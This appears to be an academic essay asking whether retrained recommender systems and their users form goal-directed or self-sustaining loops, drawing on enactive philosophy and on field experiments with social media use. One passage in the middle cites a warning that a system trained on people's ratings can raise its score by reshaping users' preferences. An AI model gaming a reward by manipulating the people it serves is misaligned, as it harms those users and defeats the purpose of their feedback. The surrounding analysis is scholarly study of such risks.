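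Kenton and colleagues also discuss a recommender that aims for clicks predicted by a model of its users. In an earlier analysis, this design counted as safe because the recommender would have no incentive to change the users' actual opinions. They point out that this depends on how the user model was built. If engineers fitted it to past clicks, as is common, then a change in how recommendations influence people would change the predicted clicks, and therefore the recommendations. The recommender would be adapting to how it influences people, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a sign that its influence is goal-directed.

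That conclusion is too strong for plain retraining. One video might have a signal of 4 minutes and a feedback strength of 0.5, and another a signal of 8 minutes and no feedback. When the prediction for each is 8, visitors watch both for 8 minutes on average, so the logged averages match and retraining returns 8 for both. A platform that aimed to lengthen viewing would treat the two differently, because only promoting the first adds minutes. Plain retraining passes the causal test, but its objective is a small error on the log, and it responds to its own influence only as far as that influence changes the log.

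*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) argues that *Discovering Agents* never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. A researcher can write the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent in one version and none in the other. For a retraining loop, the result could depend on whether the researcher draws the viewers' response as a mechanism that retraining can learn about or as an ordinary variable.

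Even if researchers agreed on how to draw the model, the causal test would not settle the enactive question. It can identify the objective a system adapts to, which in plain retraining is the loss, but not whether that objective arose within the system or was given to it by someone. Kenton and colleagues say that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, and here that process includes engineers who already have goals.

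### What carries over from language models

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions of 2009 to large language models and conclude that the models are not autonomous agents. Their reasons concern a model whose parameters stay fixed while people use it, so only some of them apply to a model that is regularly retrained.

On individuality, they argue that a language model is not the product of its own activity, and that its activity doesn't even directly affect it, because processing a text after training leaves the parameters unchanged. They compare the model to the main character of *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes. The point about unchanged parameters doesn't apply to a deployment feedback loop, where people's responses to one model shape the parameters of the next, so the loop has a memory of its effects. Their other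 reasons on individuality do apply, since people and equipment outside the model keep it running, and the hardware works the same way whatever it computes.

Barandiaran and Almendros reach a mixed conclusion about asymmetry in language models. A model starts only when prompted and then proceeds to an answer, but it becomes more of a source of its own activity when its output is fed back into it and it has tools and stored notes. A video recommender also starts only when a visitor arrives. Retraining lets it influence its own behavior more slowly, although a schedule triggers the retraining.

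On normativity, they argue that a language model isn't precarious and that its loss function is "completely extrinsic" to its operations. Both points also apply to the retrained platform. They also argue that language models don't notice their own mistakes unless a user asks. This argument is weaker because, as they acknowledge, developers now often train models to evaluate their own reasoning, and because a system could detect errors by a standard that someone else had given it.

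They distinguish automatic systems, which operate without human intervention, from autonomous systems, which define their own identity and norms. A nightly retraining job is automatic, and running untouched for a year doesn't make it autonomous.

The outside-optimizer argument is harder to make when the standard comes from users. Developers of language models commonly train them on people's ratings of their answers, and Krueger and colleagues warn that a system can then improve its score by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. If developers keep collecting ratings from people who have grown used to earlier models, the loop shapes the standard used to judge the next model. The engineers still chose to follow ratings, but they no longer determine what earns a high rating. Such a standard is closer to one from within the loop than any fixed loss is. It still falls short of an enactive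 norm, because a rating that the loop has shaped need not favour what keeps the loop going.

### Standards from natural selection

Defenders of the self-sustaining reading can reply that organisms didn't choose their standards either. Natural selection shaped the bacterium's preference for sugar, much as engineers chose accuracy as the recommender's objective. If a standard counted only when it came from within the system, no organism would have norms.

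Barandiaran and colleagues say that an agent can define itself and still depend heavily on other agents and its surroundings during development and evolution. They focus on what sustains the norm now. If someone reversed a bacterium's response so that it swam away from food, it would starve, because its metabolism would still need food. The platform's training job, by contrast, would still run every night if someone reversed its loss so that training preferred the worst predictions. Any resulting harm would affect the loop through users or managers who objected.

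So the reply works against the simplest version of the outside-optimizer argument, which is based only on the fact that people wrote the loss, but not against a version based on what happens when the loss changes.

Selection also exposes a disagreement between the causal test and the enactive definition. The simulated bacterium that senses only food would keep swimming towards sugar if sugar became poisonous. By the reasoning Kenton and colleagues apply to the thermostat, the individual bacterium isn't an agent, but the bacterium together with the evolution of its lineage is. Barandiaran and colleagues would look at whether the individual's swimming depends on its metabolism, as it does in the bacterium they use as an example of an agent. A retraining loop meets the causal test because it adapts, but not the enactive definition, because it has no metabolism whose needs could give it a norm.

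### Whether a cell can be wrong

A more radical objection is that even the bacterium has no norms. Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo (2013), in *The only wrong cell is the dead one*, argue that self-maintenance yields only dispositions, tendencies to behave in certain ways under certain conditions. Sugar is disposed to dissolve in water, and a heavy smoker to light up on seeing a cigarette. The smoker may obey a doctor's advice to stop while the craving persists. Heras-Escribano and colleagues count this advice as a norm because it can hold a disposition back. They see nothing that could play this role for a single cell, and nobody who could correct the cell.

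They support this with Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of following a rule. A pupil who has learned to add 2 reaches 1000 and continues with 1004. When told that this is wrong, he says he understood the rule as adding 2 up to 1000, then 4 up to 2000, and so on. All his earlier answers fit that rule too. If whatever he does counts as following his own rule, he can never be wrong, so there is no rule. They conclude that having a norm requires being able to tell "it is correct" from "it seems correct to me", and that only a community that corrects its members makes this possible.

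Heras-Escribano and colleagues also argue that the enactive account is circular, because it explains individuality by action, action by norms, and norms by the maintenance of individuality. This objection is less convincing, because no step in the full definition in *Defining Agency* depends on a later one. The definition first identifies a network by the dependencies among its processes, then derives norms from the conditions the network needs, and only then introduces action.

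The argument about correction is stronger. A cell can do things that kill it, and Heras-Escribano and colleagues accept that its behaviour can be goal-directed and can succeed or fail. But they deny that failing is the same as being incorrect. Enactive philosophers can answer that by a norm they mean only that some conditions are better than others for the cell's survival. However, they have not always distinguished this meaning from correctness. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, traces the enactive concepts of value and normativity to their roots and finds "a problematic ambiguity" in how their proponents define them.

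If Heras-Escribano and colleagues are right, organisms don't have norms of their own either, so the loop's borrowed norms don't distinguish it from an organism. They still think a history of adaptation and selection sets living systems apart. Their view also doesn't make the loop any more self-sustaining, and the difference in precariousness remains.

In the outside-optimizer argument, the enactivist treats a standard that comes from the engineers as a defect. Heras-Escribano and colleagues hold that norms always come from outside the individual, so on their account a loop that engineers check and correct has more of what a norm requires than a solitary bacterium does. But correction needs something independent to check against, and at a stable point the log matches the model's predictions partly because the model shaped the log. Engineers who check only that log cannot distinguish a prediction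 that is correct about the video from one that merely seems correct.

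## Whether the model and its users sustain a pattern together

The tests so far apply to the model and its retraining, with viewers counted as part of the loop's surroundings. A defender of the self-sustaining reading can object that the model may be part of something larger that maintains itself, just as a kidney can't keep itself alive but is part of an animal that can. The larger whole could be a user's habit, the exchange between one user and the system, or the entire platform and its users. Enactive philosophers have written about digital habits, but applying their criteria to a model that engineers keep retraining is still an inference.

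### Habits that an interface favours

*Personal Autonomy and (Digital) Technology* (2023), by Marta Pérez-Verdugo and Xabier Barandiaran, bases personal autonomy on the network of sensorimotor schemes that makes up an agent. An interface makes some networks of habits easier to perform and others harder, so its design directly affects the user's autonomy. For instance, when a video app starts the next video automatically, people can keep watching without moving but have to reach for a button to stop. Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran distinguish technologies that enhance autonomy from those that diminish it, and they count "dark patterns", designs that manoeuvre people into choices they would not otherwise make, among the latter.

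*The Enactive Approach to Habits* reports that several enactivists count processes in the environment as parts of a habit. On this view, the platform can be part of a user's habit. According to *Bringing Forth Within*, a habit's viability also depends on particular social and material structures. The habit of opening a video app every morning at breakfast depends on the feed in this way, because it would end if the feed were never worth opening.

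The platform in turn needs people who return. *Attention is all they need* (González de la Torre, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2024) describes a cycle in which people take part, companies extract data from what they do, and developers tune the platform so that people take part again. Because an agent is a web of habits, a habit of engagement can succeed by its own standard and still damage the rest of the web, much as the simulated robot's light-avoiding habit would have persisted while its battery ran down. The paper calls the capture of attention inherently detrimental, but its argument supports a weaker claim, that capture can harm people even when it works as designed. By contrast, Marin's *Becoming oneself online* treats social media platforms as spaces that foster their users' self-transformation.

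### Paying people to use their phones less

If people's use of these apps is a habit, a temporary interruption should have effects that outlast it. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) tested this in a field experiment with about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook and Instagram ads. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they used their smartphones. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for 153 minutes a day.

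A random quarter of the participants could earn $50 for each hour they cut from their daily average over three weeks, up to $150, which works out at $2.50 per hour avoided. They learned about the payment three weeks before the period began.

| Period | Reduction in daily use, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Three weeks before payment | 5 minutes |
| Three weeks of payment | 56 minutes |
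| First three weeks after payment | 19 minutes |
| Next three weeks | 12 minutes |

The 56-minute reduction was 39% of the control group's use. The Hamilton Project (2026), an economic policy programme at the Brookings Institution, describes the persistence after payment as "a key signature of habit formation". Participants had predicted this persistence quite accurately, yet they hardly cut down in advance, although doing so would have made the paid weeks easier. Allcott and colleagues conclude that people know about their habit but act as if they were not paying attention to it.

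Their economic model represents the habit as a stock s, which grows with use x and wears off over time. In the simpler of their two versions, each three-week period follows

$$s_{t+1}=\rho\,(s_t+x_t), \qquad x_t=\lambda s_t+c$$

Here c covers everything that draws people to the apps apart from the habit, including temptation in the moment. The estimates are about 0.30 for ρ and 1.15 for λ, so an extra minute of daily use in one period adds about 0.34 minutes (0.30 × 1.15) in the next. Cutting daily use by 56 minutes in one period reduces it by about 19 minutes in the next.

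The equations have the same linear form as Hardt's recursion, with c in place of the stable signal. Combining them gives a factor of ρ(1 + λ), or 0.64, so after payment ends, the reduction in use shrinks by about a third every three weeks. It falls below one minute after about five months. In the model, habit accounts for 75 of the 153 daily minutes and c for the other 78. If c vanished, use would fall to 75 minutes in the first period, then 48, then 31. By the withdrawal test, the habit is externally supported, although it nearly doubles the use that the apps' own pull would produce.

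This conclusion depends partly on the form of the model. Allcott and colleagues assume linear demand, which rules out a self-supported level of use in advance, as in Hardt's loop. The raw figures do show that the paid group's average use was returning to its old level, not settling at a lower one. The average could still hide a minority who crossed a threshold and never went back.

A separate, randomly assigned group could set daily time limits on their apps, which reduced use by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. The habit model predicts that this effect should grow as the habit weakens, but it shrank slightly. The lasting effect of the payment might have come from something other than habit in the enactive sense. Allcott and colleagues mention that people may learn and then forget, or that their online connections may lapse through neglect. The experiment took place early in the coronavirus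 pandemic, and its participants were not representative of American adults.

Participants were divided on whether the habit was bad for them. At the start, 42% said they used their phones the right amount, and almost everyone else said they used them too much. Most thought their phones made their lives better, and 19% thought they made them worse. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that captured attention always harms people, though many participants clearly had a habit they wanted to weaken.

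Allcott and colleagues measured only the user's side of the loop, recording how long people used each app but not what it displayed. When someone uses an app less for three weeks, its recommender also gets less data, which may make its recommendations less tempting afterwards. Part of the lasting effect could therefore have come from the recommender's data and not from a change in the person. Web browsers, which accounted for 44 minutes of daily use, have no single recommender to adapt.

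### Two people in a corridor

An interaction can also keep itself going when neither participant wants it to. *Participatory Sense-Making* (De Jaegher and Di Paolo, 2007) gives the example of two people who meet in a narrow corridor and step to the same side to let each other pass. This keeps them face to face, and because the corridor leaves few other moves, they are likely to step to the same side again. The interaction ends when one of them does something different, such as inviting the other to go first.

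De Jaegher and Di Paolo use "sense-making" for the way a living being relates to its world in terms of what matters to it. In participatory sense-making, people coordinate this activity as they interact, and the interaction can produce meanings that neither would have reached alone. They illustrate this with a conversation over a video link with a short delay. One speaker praises a presentation, hears nothing, takes the silence for disagreement and tones down the praise. The other then gives a lukewarm reply. The delay has changed how they value the presentation in their conversation, though neither intended this.

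On their definition, a social interaction requires the participants to regulate their contact with each other in a way that makes the interaction an autonomous process, with the closure and precariousness that enactivists require of a living system. The participants must also remain autonomous themselves, although the interaction may widen or narrow what they can do. Two people who warm each other at a crowded bus stop are not interacting socially, because neither regulates the exchange of heat. A dance is not a social interaction either if one dancer gives up all autonomy and is simply moved by the other.

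Coordination alone is much easier to achieve than a pattern that both sides sustain together. Pendulum clocks on the same wall synchronize through tiny vibrations, and De Jaegher and Di Paolo cite an experiment in which people swinging pendulums by hand tended to synchronize when they could see each other, even though they were trying not to. A good match between what a recommender displays and what a viewer likes is therefore weak evidence of anything more than coordination.

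### Whether a recommender can take part

A recommender can produce something like the corridor pattern. Suppose a viewer dislikes a series of videos but watches each one to the end, to see whether it improves or to work out how to block it. The platform logs a long watch time and shows more of the series. The viewer's attempts to be done with the series help keep it on the screen, which prompts more attempts. The pattern breaks when the viewer uses another channel, such as a "not interested" button.

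This example meets part of the first demand, because what the viewer does affects whether the exchange continues, and the exchange affects what the viewer does next. But the definition requires at least two autonomous agents, and a recommender doesn't qualify if the earlier conclusions about individuality and norms are right. A platform that regulates the exchange comes closer to meeting the asymmetry condition, but it regulates by a standard that engineers have set. De Jaegher and Di Paolo hold that when one party has no autonomy, the encounter reduces to the other party's dealings with a non-social world, in which the supposed partner is a tool, an object or a problem.

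A weaker claim is that the exchange is a self-sustaining, non-social process, without requiring two agents. The corridor pattern doesn't seem to need two people with purposes, since two simple robots with the same rule for stepping aside could get stuck in it. The weaker claim may hold for a single evening of viewing. It doesn't extend easily to a stable model, because the evening's pattern arises in the fast loop that reacts to the last few videos, and retraining happens later.

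A 1985 experiment by Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen, whose work De Jaegher and Di Paolo discuss, suggests a way to test whether live responses matter. Mothers and babies interacted through television monitors. When a recording of the mother from earlier in the same session replaced the live picture, the babies became upset, although her face was as expressive as before. A platform could give some viewers a live recommender and others a recorded sequence of the same quality that does not respond to what they do. If both groups carried on in the same way, the live responses would contribute little to sustaining the pattern. This would show whether viewers depend on the responses, but not whether the recommender is a participant.

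The recommender may be better understood as a channel between people, like the delayed video link. Video makers watch their numbers and adjust, and viewers react to what they make. Both are autonomous agents, and the ranking changes what each can learn about the other. However, De Jaegher and Di Paolo developed their account for face-to-face encounters, in which people regulate their contact with a particular person, whereas a video maker may be adjusting to 40,000 anonymous views.

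### A city that learns from its own visits

Researchers describe the deployment feedback loop between a platform and its whole population as human-AI coevolution. In *The urban impact of AI*, Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo (2026) simulated this loop for apps that recommend places to visit, using records of real visits in New York and Tokyo. On each simulated trip, a person follows the recommender with a fixed probability and otherwise returns to a familiar place or explores a new one. The recommender retrains at regular intervals on the visits it helped bring about.

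Mauro and colleagues found that recommendations made each person's visits more varied but concentrated visits across the city on fewer venues. Much of the extra variety came from places that were already popular, so people's visits also became more alike. The pattern was consistent, although its strength varied with the type of recommender.

The simulation captures mutual influence but cannot test whether the city and the recommender depend on each other. The researchers took each trip's category, such as restaurant or park, from what the person really did, so the reasons for going out came from outside the loop. The rules by which people choose also stayed fixed, apart from their growing lists of familiar places. If the recommender disappeared, the simulated people would go on visiting restaurants, as most real people would.

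Evidence from real platforms is scarce because, as Mauro and colleagues point out, only the companies have the technical and legal means to observe the whole loop. Mauro and colleagues knew of no experiment in which outside researchers had been able to analyse the platforms' impact. In July 2025, the European Union published detailed rules under its Digital Services Act on approved researchers' access to platform data.

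### The effort of showing that one has changed

If a population and a model sustain a pattern together, an individual should find it hard to leave it. *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (2019) proposes a measure of this difficulty for recommender systems, the barrier-to-exit, which estimates how much effort users must spend before the system registers that their preferences have changed.

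An invented example shows what such a measure can detect. Suppose a platform estimates a viewer's interest in cookery each day as nine tenths of the previous estimate plus one tenth of cookery's share of that day's viewing. The estimate is 0.8 when she loses interest. If she watches other videos every day and no cookery, the estimate takes 20 days to fall below 0.1. But the estimate also affects how much cookery the platform shows her, and she may watch some of it out of convenience. If cookery's share of her viewing is half the current estimate, the fall takes 41 days, about twice as long, because the platform's prediction influences the evidence used to update it.

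In the lending example with selective labels, the barrier is infinite for the large group of applicants, because nothing they do can produce a record that would change the bank's prediction.

A high barrier-to-exit shows that a pattern resists change, which is a weaker property than self-maintenance. A platform that never updated its estimates would have the highest possible barrier, and its predictions would need no upkeep. Similarly, the viewer's estimate in the example stays at 0.8 until she returns, even if that takes a year, whereas an unvisited node in the simulated robot fades. The barrier-to-exit would be more informative alongside a measure of how quickly a pattern fades when nobody renews it.

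### Feeds without the ranking

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), by Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra, Jennifer Pan and colleagues, reports experiments conducted with Meta on more than 20,000 consenting users each of Facebook and Instagram. For three months around the 2020 American election, the researchers removed the model's contribution for a random group on each platform by replacing the usual algorithmic ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first.

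People with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on both platforms, and they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. However, their political polarization, political knowledge and the other main attitudes in the study did not change significantly.

The withdrawal test removes a video's own appeal and keeps the model. This experiment did the reverse, removing the model's predictions and keeping the appeal of friends and posts. Ranking had evidently accounted for part of the time people spent on the platforms, though most kept using them without it. Their political attitudes persisted, which counts against the idea that the ranking and its users were together sustaining those attitudes. However, three months may be too short for political attitudes to fade. Some of the ranking's effects also remained, because the participants' friends kept their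 ranked feeds and earlier recommendations had probably influenced whom the participants followed.

Allcott and colleagues disturbed only the users, and Guess and colleagues disturbed only the ranking, so neither study could show whether the users and the model each restore the other after a disturbance. To test that, an experimenter would need to disturb the users in one group, the model in another and both in a third.

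Suppose that a viewer's taste for cookery and the model's estimate of it both stand at 10, and engineers reset the estimate to 6. If each side then moves halfway towards the other, they meet at 8 and stay there. Part of the old value survives, but nothing returns them to 10, and another reset would shift them again. If the two sustained the pattern together, the viewer's behaviour would instead bring the estimate back to 10. The effect of a payment that changed only the viewer would also fade, as the recommendations drew her back. The pair would move to a new resting point only if someone changed both sides far enough at the same time.

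### How wide the unit can be

If we can widen the unit freely, we can find self-sustaining organizations almost anywhere. A printed newspaper and its regular readers depend on each other. The readers' habit of reading it at breakfast ends if the paper closes, and the paper closes if enough readers give up the habit. The same holds for a video platform and its users, and the participation models describe how this mutual dependence can collapse. But the newspaper has no model and retrains nothing, so such dependence gives no reason to call a performatively stable model self-sustaining.

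Thompson's test for closure limits the widening if an observer applies it to every proposed process. The platform and its users may form a closed circle, but retraining isn't part of it if people keep opening the app after engineers freeze the model. The test also guards against leaving out a process just because it belongs to a different kind of thing, such as a company or a piece of software.

Precariousness is a further limit, because a file of model parameters doesn't decay even when the unit includes a million users. If the larger unit is supposed to be social, De Jaegher and Di Paolo also require that its participants keep their autonomy. This excludes a platform that controls its users so completely that they contribute nothing of their own, however stable the result.

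Some narrower units could pass. For example, a café might get all its customers from an app that retrains every week on the previous month's visits. If the app stops recommending the café, the visits stop and the café closes. If the visits stop first, the app stops recommending the café within a few weeks. The recommendation, the visits and the café's trade therefore form a closed and precarious set. The weekly retraining is an outside condition, as sunlight is for a plant, because it would continue if the café closed. The set still depends on it, because without retraining the app would keep recommending the café after the visits stopped.

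Mauro and colleagues could not have found a café that depends on recommendations to stay open, because their simulation used a fixed list of venues that never close. In a real city, an observer could look for one by no longer recommending a random selection of venues and counting who still came. A café with enough passers-by to pay the rent would survive without the recommendation, so the feedback loop would not be closed there.
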